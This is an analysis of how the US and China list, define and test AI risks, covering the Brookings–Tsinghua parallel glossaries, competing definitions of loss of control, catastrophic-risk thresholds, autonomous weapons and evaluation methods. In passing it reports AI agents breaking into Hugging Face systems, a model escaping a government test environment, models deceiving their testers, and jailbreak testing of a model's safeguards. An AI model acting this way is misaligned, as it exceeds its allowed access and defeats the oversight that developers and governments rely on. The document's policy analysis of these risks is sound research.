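In May 2026 three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and required developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

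### The lists side by side

| Risk | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Central: CAISI's remit, the Action Plan, the June 2026 order and memorandum, Bessent's remarks | Central: framework 1.0, and a category of its own in 3.0 |
| CBRN weapons | Central, especially biological and chemical: CAISI's remit, the Action Plan, Bessent's remarks | Named in frameworks 1.0 and 2.0, with missiles; less prominent than political content in binding rules |
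| Loss of control | Named by Bessent; the Action Plan supports research on controlling AI | Prominent: Xi's July speech, the May 2026 agent policy, framework 3.0 |
| Unreliable systems in infrastructure | Infrastructure appears in the June 2026 texts, mainly as a security matter | Framework 1.0 covers AI errors in finance, energy, telecoms and transport; 3.0 adds robots and chain accidents |
| Nuclear and other military use | The 2024 nuclear statement, the June 2026 texts, Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting | The 2024 nuclear statement; no military category in framework 1.0 |
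| Disinformation | Low: the Action Plan drops "misinformation" and treats deepfakes mainly as a problem for courts | High: framework 1.0 covers false information and "cognitive warfare" |
| Harm to children and jobs | Growing concern about children; the Action Plan answers job losses with retraining | Growing concern about children; framework 2.0 warns of falling demand for labour |
| Threats to political order | No general category; CAISI checks Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points | Central: the main purpose of binding AI rules, and "ideological security" in framework 1.0 |

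The Chinese column is fuller partly because TC260 tried to classify every kind of AI risk, while the American texts address only the few that their drafters consider urgent. Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, and a risk's inclusion doesn't show how much the government cares about it. Sheehan and Singer judge the government's priorities by its binding rules, which have so far dealt mainly with politically sensitive content. By that measure, weapons and loss of control were still emerging concerns in 2025. The new rules on agents suggest that loss of control has since become a higher priority.

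Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them. The official texts support his claim on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but less so on disinformation and political order, where the governments disagree about whether AI safety policy should address them at all.

### An earlier comparison of 44 documents

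*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) systematically tested how far the two countries' texts overlap. The researchers collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, government policies and company papers. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its own public.

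The researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and extracted 430 passages. They sorted these by risk and by method of governance, using a classification adapted from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Two of them graded the overlap on each subject. "Strong" meant that most of the material agreed, "moderate" that there was agreement but also important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

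| Overlap | Risks |
|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about the system; the system does not perform reliably |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; unexplained decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | Privacy |

The two risks on which the governments overlap most concern ordinary product quality. Neither would need a summit, and Siddiqui and colleagues suggested leaving reliability to technical standards bodies. They recommended that official talks cover dangerous capabilities and the spread of advanced AI to non-state actors, even though the governments overlapped only moderately on dangerous capabilities. They acknowledged that common ground does not necessarily show where talks would be most valuable.

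"Dangerous capabilities" also combined several subjects on which the two countries overlapped to very different degrees. Overlap was quite strong on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Chinese testers treated hazardous chemicals as a form of forbidden content, in the same broad category as gambling and pornography, while American officials asked how much a model would add to what a would-be attacker could already find online. Some on the Chinese side were concerned about models that copy themselves or evade oversight, though Americans discussed this far more.

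The grades rest on the judgment of the researchers, who settled disagreements by discussion and did not formally measure how consistently different readers would sort the passages. The two sets of documents also came from different kinds of sources. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese passages, so the Chinese results partly reflect the views of businesses such as Alibaba and Tencent. Executive-branch documents, especially Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, supplied 161 of the 189 American passages.

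Trump has since rescinded that order, which removed much of the American evidence. His officials have also avoided the word "safety". Vice-President JD Vance said that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". The administration still treats weapons and hacking as national security concerns, but it has dropped the previous government's interest in bias and misinformation.

China moved in the opposite direction. In 2024 TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one version of a safety standard but removed them from a later draft. The first framework, published after Siddiqui and colleagues had finished their analysis, listed both kinds of weapon. By 2026 Chinese officials were also writing in detail about models that deceive their testers. A new comparison would probably find more agreement on weapons and loss of control, and less on fairness, than the earlier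 analysis did.

### Xiao's three-part agenda

Xiao proposed in September 2026 that the two governments organise their talks with a ready-made classification from the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations compiled the 2026 edition under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to Liu and Yuan (2026), in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*. It divides risks by how the harm comes about:

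- Misuse is harm that someone causes deliberately with an AI system, for example by using it to break into a hospital's network.
- Malfunction is harm that nobody intended. It ranges from a wrong medical answer to an agent that escapes human control.
- Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI, even when each system works as designed. Job losses are an example.

The international report has a practical advantage over China's TC260 framework because neither government owns it. It also keeps related problems together by placing loss of control under malfunction, whereas the TC260 framework treats it both as a flaw in models and as a wider effect on society.

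Xiao narrows the first category to misuse "by nonstate actors", while the report's own category also includes attackers backed by governments. Her version keeps the two governments' suspicions of each other out of the opening discussion. She considers misuse by nonstate actors the most promising area for early cooperation, starting with cyber and biological risks, and would add fraud and deepfakes.

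For malfunctions, she proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly. She thinks systemic risks may be the least politically sensitive area, and suggests that the two governments show goodwill by working together on children's safety, employment and education. She may be right about children's safety, but systemic risks could also include AI's effects on public opinion and social order, which are among the most sensitive subjects in China.

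Her scheme does not obviously cover the deliberate military use of AI. She discusses the military danger as a kind of accident, in which one country mistakes a false warning or an AI error for an attack. The 2024 nuclear statement and the understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen concern deliberate government decisions, so officials would need to add a fourth heading or discuss them separately.

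### Dangers from third parties

Both governments name AI-assisted hacking and weapons-making as risks, and both fear that terrorists and criminals will use AI for these purposes. These are the easiest risks to list, since neither government accuses the other by naming them and both have their own reasons to act. A criminal group that could shut down a power grid in Texas could probably do the same in Guangdong, and a pathogen made in one country could spread to the other.

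Chinese specialists have also been studying AI misuse by non-state actors. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published a full report on it in March 2026, after discussing it with the Brookings Institution in Munich. In April, scientists from several countries, including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, signed a statement in London calling cyberattacks and biological misuse shared threats. According to a Tsinghua University news report, they warned that non-state actors with limited skills could acquire some of the hacking abilities of states within a year.

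The two governments agree on who might misuse AI, but they could still disagree about whose models those people would use. Chinese companies publish many of their best models as *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, run and modify. American negotiators could reasonably argue that this gives criminals access to dangerous abilities. TC260 accepted part of that argument in version 2.0, warning that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. In version 3.0 it criticised both open and closed models, noting that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that outsiders cannot easily check the safeguards on closed models, the kind that leading American companies sell.

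The two governments could leave that argument for later when they draft a list. The list would only need to record that neither government wants terrorists to obtain these abilities, whichever country's model supplies them.

Loss of control is nearly as easy to list, because the feared actor is the AI system itself. Both countries have also had embarrassing incidents, so neither government can credibly claim that only the other's companies have this problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. A month later, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the barriers of a British government test environment, according to The Standard. Agreeing on precautions would be harder than agreeing on the risk, for the same competitive reasons that make limits on development hard to agree on.

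### Dangers each government sees in the other

Both governments also worry about cyberattacks, whether by each other or by criminals. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's most important information systems. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to The Standard. TC260 also warned in version 3.0 that uneven AI development upsets the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace. American officials have long made similar complaints about Chinese hackers.

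The two sides also distrust each other's products. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using it. The United States has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters on security grounds, and its officials have considered extra reviews of Chinese models. Xiao fears these measures could feed a cycle of retaliation that undermines the dialogue.

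Officials could still put "attacks on critical infrastructure" on a common list, but each government would read the phrase as describing the other's conduct and could sign without changing its own. Xiao's suggestion that the two sides identify protected categories of infrastructure is more useful because it specifies the targets without specifying who might attack them. A promise not to attack hospitals, for example, would apply equally to American and Chinese hackers. It would also commit both governments to more than a list of risks does.

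Disinformation is harder still. Version 1.0 of the framework includes the use of AI for "cognitive warfare" and for interference in other countries' internal affairs. The Trump administration removed misinformation from its domestic risk guide, but it still wants CAISI to look for Chinese propaganda in Chinese models. Both governments object to foreign influence through AI, but they would struggle to agree on an example, since each regards some of its own messages as ordinary public information.

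The nuclear statement is a partial exception for military AI. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao argues that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and that both countries should also consider its possible benefits there. He suggests examining deployment and decision-making step by step to identify specific risks. He expects this to remain difficult while trust is low, because it would require discussing how each country's forces work.

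### Risks that matter mainly to one government

Political control is the clearest Chinese priority that Washington does not share. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary in South Korea's OhmyNews, says that version 3.0 still covers cognitive warfare, the loss of cultural diversity and threats to state ideology, and that American documents do not. Threats to ideology could include criticism of the Communist Party, which American negotiators would not agree to call a risk.

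TC260 also lists American export policy as a safety risk. In versions 1.0 and 3.0 of its framework, it warned that certain countries use technology barriers and export controls to disrupt the global AI supply chain, which could cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. Version 3.0 places this among AI's inherent risks, in the same broad category as false output and poisoned training data. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides, according to OhmyNews. If Chinese officials brought the whole framework into talks, they would also be raising the chip dispute.

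Washington's equivalent is the copying of American models. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, and American officials suspect that Chinese companies have used it to catch up. After the release of Kimi K3, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. Beijing would presumably refuse to call distillation an AI safety risk for the same reason Washington would refuse to list its export controls.

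### The contest over definitions

Some Chinese scholars doubt that anyone can neatly separate the real risks from the strategic ones. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) argues that defining AI risk has itself become a form of international competition. She begins with the puzzle of why countries go back to competing even though their scientists and officials keep agreeing that AI threatens everyone.

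Dong begins her explanation by contrasting AI with nuclear weapons. Experts can objectively measure the dangers of blast and radiation, but nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether AI's greatest danger is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligent machines. Governments and companies can therefore promote the definition of AI risk that suits them. According to Dong, American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" supports its case against Western dominance. Whoever gets a definition accepted as scientific consensus gains influence over later rules and markets.

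The entries on export controls and foreign backdoors fit her argument well, since each government has classified a rival's policy or product as a danger. But the official lists also include entries that are awkward for the governments that wrote them. TC260 warned about open models although Chinese companies owe much of their international success to them, and CAISI tests American models as well as foreign ones. Strategic interest does not explain those choices very well. It also does not explain why both governments worry about terrorists with biological weapons, since defining that as a risk gives neither an obvious advantage.

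Dong herself says that acknowledging the contest does not mean denying the dangers. She thinks a single international framework for AI risk is neither achievable nor necessary, and would rather let different approaches compete and inform each other. On that view, American and Chinese officials would do better to keep separate lists and mark the entries that match. Beijing could keep ideological security on its list and Washington could keep model theft on its own.

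## Agreeing what the terms mean

American and Chinese officials could list the same risk and mean different things by it. Even specialists writing in English disagree over the basic categories. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) that confusion over how to define and rank severe AI hazards could make it harder for policymakers to see what each one means for national security.

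The most detailed American and Chinese work on this problem comes from a track-two dialogue between the Brookings Institution (another Washington think tank) and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing. Their teams have discussed AI in national security since October 2019. They have produced *parallel definitions*, in which each side publishes its own definition of a term for comparison and nobody merges the two.

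### Two glossaries instead of one

In the early rounds, each team sent the other memos on how it thought AI systems could fail. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who leads the American team, said in the Brookings Institution's *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that the lack of shared definitions had limited how precisely the two sides could understand each other.

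At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed six terms, including autonomous weapons systems and human-machine interaction. According to the Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they chose to compare the definitions that their governments' agencies had already published rather than look for the "lowest common denominator". Neither team could have changed its government's wording, and a compromise would probably have been vaguer than either original.

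Both glossaries came out on 30 August 2024. The Brookings Institution (2024) posted the American one, and Tsinghua CISS published the Chinese one in English as *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). They use the same five headings, which range from weapons to the relationship between people and machines. The Chinese glossary has 26 numbered entries.

Neither glossary is official. The Americans took many of their definitions from Pentagon documents but stressed that official policy would override the glossary. The Chinese experts used military encyclopedias, national technical standards and a Chinese government paper on autonomous weapons. The Chinese-language edition names the 14 members of the Chinese working group, who include Xiao, Dong and two professors from the National University of Defense Technology, a military university. The definitions are therefore reasonable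 evidence of how specialists close to each government use these words.

The teams turned to AI risks in February 2025. They proposed 20 terms, and each side then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The nine that Brookings added the next month include catastrophic risk, strategic stability and unintentional escalation. On 20 January 2026, both sides published definitions of "loss of control". The Chinese definition is in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026).

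The American glossary does not define "incident", "frontier model" or "super intelligence", so officials would need to work on those terms themselves.

### What counts as losing control

The American definition of loss of control covers any situation in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". Possible causes include *misalignment*, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and a system's ability to deceive people, improve itself or copy itself.

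Li Qiang, who directs the Military Law Institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the much longer Chinese text. He found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, so he started from the ordinary meaning of "control" and treated anything short of it as a loss of control. By his definition, people have lost control if a system fails to operate according to their intended objectives, or if they cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

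His wording on oversight and intervention is close to the American definition, but the part about intended objectives covers much more, because a system can miss its objectives while people can still switch it off.

Li also quotes other Chinese documents on two narrower kinds of loss of control. One is an agent departing from its planned behaviour, with unpredictable physical consequences. The other is loss of control over weapons knowledge, under which Li lists the warning in version 2.0 of the TC260 framework about terrorists using AI to make weapons.

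In the weapons case, the AI system may be doing exactly what its user asks, but the officials trying to stop weapons knowledge from spreading have lost control. The International AI Safety Report would class this as misuse.

The table applies both texts to four invented cases.

| Case | American definition | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| An agent copies itself to outside servers and its developers cannot stop it | Loss of control | Loss of control |
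| A hospital system recommends wrong doses; staff notice and switch it off | Not covered | Loss of control, because the system missed its intended objectives |
| Engineers can watch a system misbehave but cannot stop it | Unclear, because they can still oversee it | Loss of control, because they cannot intervene |
| A model obediently helps a terrorist make a nerve agent | Not covered | Loss of control, under the weapons category |

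These differences would matter as soon as the incident channel opened. If OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, the break-in meets Li's definition. Under the American definition, officials would first have to find out whether OpenAI's staff could still direct or oversee the agents. If the two governments agreed to report "loss of control" without defining it, Beijing might expect a call about events that Washington considered ordinary malfunctions.

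Translation adds to the confusion. In the English version of Li's text, developers "will be required" to test their models regularly for loss-of-control risk. The Chinese sentence describes developers testing regularly but has no word for "required", and the framework that Tsinghua CISS cites for it is not law. An American negotiator who read only the English could conclude that China had already made these tests compulsory.

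Part of Li's text is also out of date, because he quotes a warning about self-aware AI that TC260 has since replaced, in version 3.0, with a passage on reported cases. The new passage is closer to the American definition, which mentions deception but not self-awareness.

### Who answers for a system out of control

Li ends with two tests from international law. Courts use them to decide whether a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group that it supports but that is not part of its forces.

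- **Overall control** means that the state finances, trains, equips or supports the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions.
- **Effective control** requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the particular acts in question.

Effective control is harder to prove. The International Court of Justice applied that test in 1986, when it declined to hold the United States responsible for abuses by the Contras, the US-funded rebels in Nicaragua.

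Li suggests that lawyers could apply both tests to AI by replacing the armed group with "the AI system". He does not choose between them or say what would follow for state responsibility, but the choice could matter a great deal. Suppose a country sends an autonomous drone to attack an air base, and it bombs a nearby hospital that nobody had chosen as a target. Under the overall control test, the country would be responsible because it equipped the drone and planned the operation. Under the effective control test, it could deny responsibility by arguing that nobody had ordered the attack on the hospital.

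The analogy could therefore make it too easy for governments to avoid responsibility. A state is normally responsible for what its own armed forces do with their weapons. Armed groups need a separate test because their members make their own decisions and may ignore the state that pays them. If lawyers treated a drone like one of these groups, a government could use loss of control as an excuse. Li does not propose this, and it would be hard to reconcile with the 2024 Chinese glossary, whose entry on controllability makes humans ultimately responsible for AI systems.

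Applying the tests to civilian models would be harder still, because private companies build most of the powerful ones. Neither test would obviously make Washington responsible for an accident at OpenAI, or Beijing for one at Moonshot, unless government officials had helped run the system. The American definition does not mention legal responsibility. American and Chinese officials could leave it out too, as long as they stated that listing a risk did not settle who would be responsible for it.

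### When a risk becomes catastrophic

The American experts put numbers on "catastrophic risk". They define it as the risk of an event that would do at least one of the following:

- permanently harm at least 20 percent of a nation's population; or
- make at least 50 percent of its infrastructure or liveable environment unusable immediately, though not necessarily permanently.

The United States has about 340 million people, so the population test requires permanent harm to 68 million of them. China has about 1.4 billion people, so the figure there is 280 million. An event that permanently harmed 70 million people would count as catastrophic in the United States but not in China, where it would affect 5 percent of the population.

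The experts define "existential risk" by applying the same percentages to the whole world, which means permanent harm to roughly 1.6 billion people. Other writers often use the term only for human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

The infrastructure test has no minimum duration. The experts also do not say whether to measure infrastructure by value, capacity or the number of people who depend on it. As a result, a short blackout might qualify as a catastrophe when much deadlier events do not.

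| Event in the United States | Population permanently harmed | Infrastructure unusable | Catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered virus kills 10 million people | About 3 percent | Little | No |
| A nuclear explosion kills everyone in New York City | About 2.5 percent | Well under half | No |
| A cyberattack cuts off power to all of Texas for two weeks | Far below 20 percent | Well under half; about 9 percent of Americans live there | No |
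| A cyberattack blacks out most of the country for an afternoon | Very few people | Possibly more than half, briefly | Arguably yes |

The experts took these percentages from a book by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith on American defence planning in the 1960s. Pentagon officials then used similar figures to judge how much destruction they had to threaten to deter a Soviet nuclear attack. The figures make some sense for nuclear war but would be a poor threshold for action on AI, because neither government would wait until a virus endangered tens of millions of people before warning the other about it.

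They would also be hard to match with China's own scale. The American definition depends on how much harm an event could do, while TC260's five grades depend on the system and its use, so officials could not convert a grade into a percentage of the population.

### Autonomous weapons and human control

The glossaries differ even more on autonomous weapons, although both teams started from government documents. The American definition, from a 2023 Pentagon directive, covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

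The Chinese experts quote a paper that their government submitted to UN talks in 2022. China divides autonomous weapons into acceptable ones, which it would regulate, and unacceptable ones, which it would ban. An unacceptable weapon has at least these five features:

1. It carries enough force to kill.
2. No human intervenes at any point in its mission.
3. Nobody can stop it after activation.
4. It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets.
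5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people predicted.

Under the Chinese definition, a weapon apparently needs all five characteristics to count as unacceptable. Suppose a drone searches an area for radar stations and attacks any it finds. If it chooses its own targets, it is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, even if its operator can call it back. It is not unacceptable under the Chinese definition, because the operator can stop it, it attacks only radars and it does not learn.

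If the operator could no longer recall the drone, it would still not meet China's definition of an unacceptable weapon, because it would attack only radars and would not learn. But it would not meet the definition of an acceptable weapon either, since China says that people must be able to stop such a weapon at any time. It would therefore belong neither to the weapons that China wants to ban nor to those it wants to regulate.

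A joint promise to ban "unacceptable autonomous weapons" might therefore ban very little. Few commanders would want an unstoppable weapon that killed indiscriminately and behaved unpredictably, since it would endanger their own troops. The American definition would not produce a ban either, because it describes a type of weapon but sets no limits on its use.

The teams also differ on "meaningful human control", a phrase scholars coined for the role people should keep in the use of such weapons. The American definition requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon and to know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful. It also requires that the weapon be properly tested and the operators properly trained. The Chinese experts note that the phrase is not an official military term. They take it to mean that a person confirms the critical steps, such as verifying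 the target and carrying out the strike.

An operator who knowingly launched a well-tested drone into an area containing only enemy tanks might meet the American standard, even if the drone chose which tank to hit. Under the Chinese standard, someone would have to confirm the target before the strike. So even if both sides meant to honour the understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen, their officers could disagree about what it requires.

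### One Chinese word for safety and security

English speakers who work on AI usually distinguish *safety* (preventing accidents and unintended harm) from *security* (stopping deliberate attacks). The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both. Translators have to choose one each time, and their choice can change what a sentence seems to be about.

In the 2024 glossary, the Chinese experts quote two passages from their government's UN paper that both use *anquan*. The English version translates the word differently in each, so militaries must use acceptable weapons "safely" in one and keep weapons systems "secure" in the other. The entry on trustworthy AI refers to "ensuring social security", which an American could take to mean pensions, although the Chinese phrase means the safety or security of society.

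The same word, *anquan*, appears in the Chinese title of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a translator could also have called the AI Security Governance Framework. Foreign export controls, threats to ideology and models that resist shutdown look like separate policy areas in English, but all are threats to *anquan* in Chinese, which helps to explain why TC260 can put them in one document.

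The Trump administration's dislike of the word "safety" makes the ambiguity more troublesome, because Chinese officials may not distinguish it from "security". In the English readout of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi calls for both countries to prevent AI's "security risks". American readers could take this to mean hackers and spies, while Xi may also have meant accidents.

Chinese-speaking nuclear specialists use *anquan* for safety and *anbao* (安保) for security. AI negotiators could borrow that distinction, but describing the harm itself would be simpler. "An AI system damages a power station by mistake" and "criminals use AI to attack a power station" are clear in both languages.

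### Two glossaries that governments wrote

Nuclear specialists had already distinguished between these words when the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France produced an official glossary of nuclear terms. Diplomats call these countries the P5, the five nuclear powers recognised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

American and Chinese scientists published an unofficial bilingual glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms in 2008, and the US National Academies credit it with leading to the official one. *Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020) cites a P5 official who instead traced the idea to treaty negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Both accounts could be true, since the first concerns American and Chinese experts and the second concerns an older practice among American and Russian diplomats.

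The five governments set up the P5 Working Group on the Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms in 2011. They hoped it would make their nuclear consultations more efficient, according to a statement in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *P5 Conferences* (2026). China led the group, which met in Beijing each September from 2012 to 2014 and settled each entry by consensus. The group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2015) gives 227 terms in English, Chinese, French and Russian.

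The governments made agreement easier by declaring that the glossary had no legal status and committed nobody to any position in future negotiations, and by concentrating on technical subjects such as reactors, nuclear tests and the accounting of nuclear material. The section on strategic policy contains only one term, "nuclear parity", which means that two countries' nuclear forces seem roughly equal.

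The P5 Working Group on the Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms began a second round of work in 2019 and met four more times. The resulting *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms (2022 Edition)* (2022) has 60 new terms and the same disclaimer. This time the section on strategic policy has three entries, including "de-target", which means not aiming missiles at any country's territory in peacetime.

According to Hoell and Persbo, some countries without nuclear weapons complained that the first edition borrowed many definitions from existing glossaries and lacked vocabulary for disarmament. The P5 official replied that the five governments had reaffirmed the earlier work by adopting its definitions. That is a fair answer, because once a government accepts an existing definition, other countries can hold it to that definition, at least politically.

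It is harder to show that the glossary has helped anyone negotiate. No public record has surfaced of officials using either edition to settle a dispute. They have had little opportunity since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, after which senior contacts among the five nearly stopped, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Potential of the P5 Process*.

Just before that, in January 2022, the five governments had agreed on a joint statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They argued over the wording even though they had a glossary, and each insisted on adding text that weakened the original sentence, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made famous.

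To bring their approaches to AI risk closer together, the United States and the European Union wrote a shared list of AI terms through their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for officials from both sides. Their experts gave each term one definition, drawn from laws, technical standards and academic work, and set aside terms that had no settled meaning in official documents. The first edition had 65 terms.

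The experts then asked for outside comments in October and November 2023 and received 34 contributions. Nobody commented on 24 of the terms, which the experts took as a sign of emerging consensus, though commenters may just not have been interested in those terms. The second edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* amended 24 terms and added 13.

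Most of the new and amended entries are technical, such as "training data" and "neural network", and none deals with weapons or loss of control. The entry on "trustworthy AI" bases the concept on human rights and democratic values, which Beijing would be unlikely to accept. Dong sees Europe's emphasis on trustworthy AI as a way for Europe to extend its expertise in regulating data to a new technology, so she would presumably regard the entry as political too.

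No known regulation or test has relied on the EU-US list, and the same is true of the nuclear glossary. The two projects show that governments can agree on definitions, including governments that distrust each other. They are weaker evidence that officials then use those definitions. Both projects also made progress partly by avoiding or postponing the hardest terms. An American and Chinese list of AI risks could not do that, because "loss of control", one of the risks it would most need to include, is itself hard to define.

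### Shared words that hide a disagreement

Critics can reasonably object that agreeing on a phrase may hide a disagreement instead of resolving it. The P5 governments, for example, say they want to maintain "strategic stability", but they do not all mean the same thing by it, and definitions differ even between close allies like Britain and the United States. British officials use it to mean that countries have no incentive to escalate a crisis or start an arms race, according to the PIR Center's *Assessing the role of nuclear P5 in ensuring strategic stability*. The American experts at Brookings define it as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational reason to use military force first. A rapid build-up of missiles could upset stability in the British sense but not in the American one.

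The two countries could also agree on "preventing loss of control" but mean different things by it. China might point to its work on keeping weapons data out of training, and the United States to its research on models that deceive their developers. Each could truthfully say it was acting on the agreed risk without addressing the danger the other had in mind.

Parallel definitions are meant to reveal such differences. At the Brookings event in January 2025, Dong said that comparing terms had let the two teams "map out where our risk perceptions actually diverge". The entries on loss of control support her claim. If the teams had written one definition together, they would probably have dropped the weapons category, and American readers might never have learned that Chinese specialists include it in loss of control.

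But parallel definitions only help people who read both. Neither text on loss of control mentions the other, so readers have to find the differences themselves. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation funds the dialogue, called the two glossaries a "common glossary" at the same event and credited it with the 2024 nuclear statement. The teams' conversations may have influenced that statement, but the glossaries probably did not, because the teams published their first definitions after agreeing that people must control nuclear weapons.

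Officials would also have to go beyond identifying their differences to produce a list that both governments could use. Xiao suggested at the event that the two countries might eventually produce a joint glossary, and cited the nuclear glossary as an encouraging example. For "loss of control", officials could start by moving terrorists' access to weapons knowledge to a separate entry on misuse, since both governments already name that danger. They could then add a few short cases to the remaining entry, and each government could say which cases it would count as loss of control.

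The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have already tried something similar in their war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of the scenarios, avoided saying which country had caused an accident. She said the games had shown where the two sides misunderstood each other as well as where they disagreed.

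## Agreeing how to evaluate a risk

American and Chinese officials could list the same risk, define it the same way and still disagree about whether a particular model poses it, because two competent testers can examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange testing practices. That would help each side understand the other's results, but it would not make the results match.

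### From a named risk to a test result

"AI-assisted cyberattacks" is too broad to test. Testers have to narrow it down in five steps, and the two governments could make different choices at each one. For an attack on a hospital, the steps might be:

1. Scenario: criminals with little expertise use a model to break into a hospital's network and shut it down.
2. Capability: starting from one compromised computer, the model can take over the rest of the network without expert help.
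3. Test: the model attacks a replica network while testers record how far it gets.
4. Threshold: the model completes the attack in at least half of its attempts.
5. Response: the developer delays the model's release until it has better safeguards.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a risk as a path from a hazard to an event to a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A capability test measures only the hazard. The same abilities are useful in medical research, so a high score does not show that an attack is likely. Officials would have to judge the rest of the path from other evidence, such as how easily a terrorist could get laboratory equipment.

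The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI have used a test similar to the hospital example. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In July 2026 the two institutes tried it on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average.

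The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. They also noted that the test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure that a route to the target existed. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the model could attack a hospital with a good security team. If American officials had that hospital in mind and Chinese officials had a rural clinic in mind, they could interpret the same result differently.

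### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. A behaviour test measures what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for anything harmful, such as whether it cheats or resists being switched off. A safeguard test checks whether the model's protections stop a user who asks for something harmful. Gray Swan, an American AI security company, launched a public tracker on 1 December that covers all three with 17 sets of tests (Gray Swan, 2026).

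Testers have to set up a model differently to measure its capabilities than to test its safeguards. When CAISI measured the capabilities of leading American models, it used versions without their system-level safeguards, which are protections such as filters that developers add around a model. With those safeguards on, a tester might mistake a refusal for a lack of ability and conclude that a dangerous but well-protected model was weak. CAISI turned the safeguards back on to test how well they worked.

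Two tests of a model's safeguards can also give conflicting results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes two such tests of a model from a Beijing company. The first used 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. The second used ten tasks that involved building working attacks on flawed software but did not mention a malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them. A Chinese official could cite the first test to argue that GLM-5.2 refuses to help hackers, and an American official could cite the second to argue the opposite.

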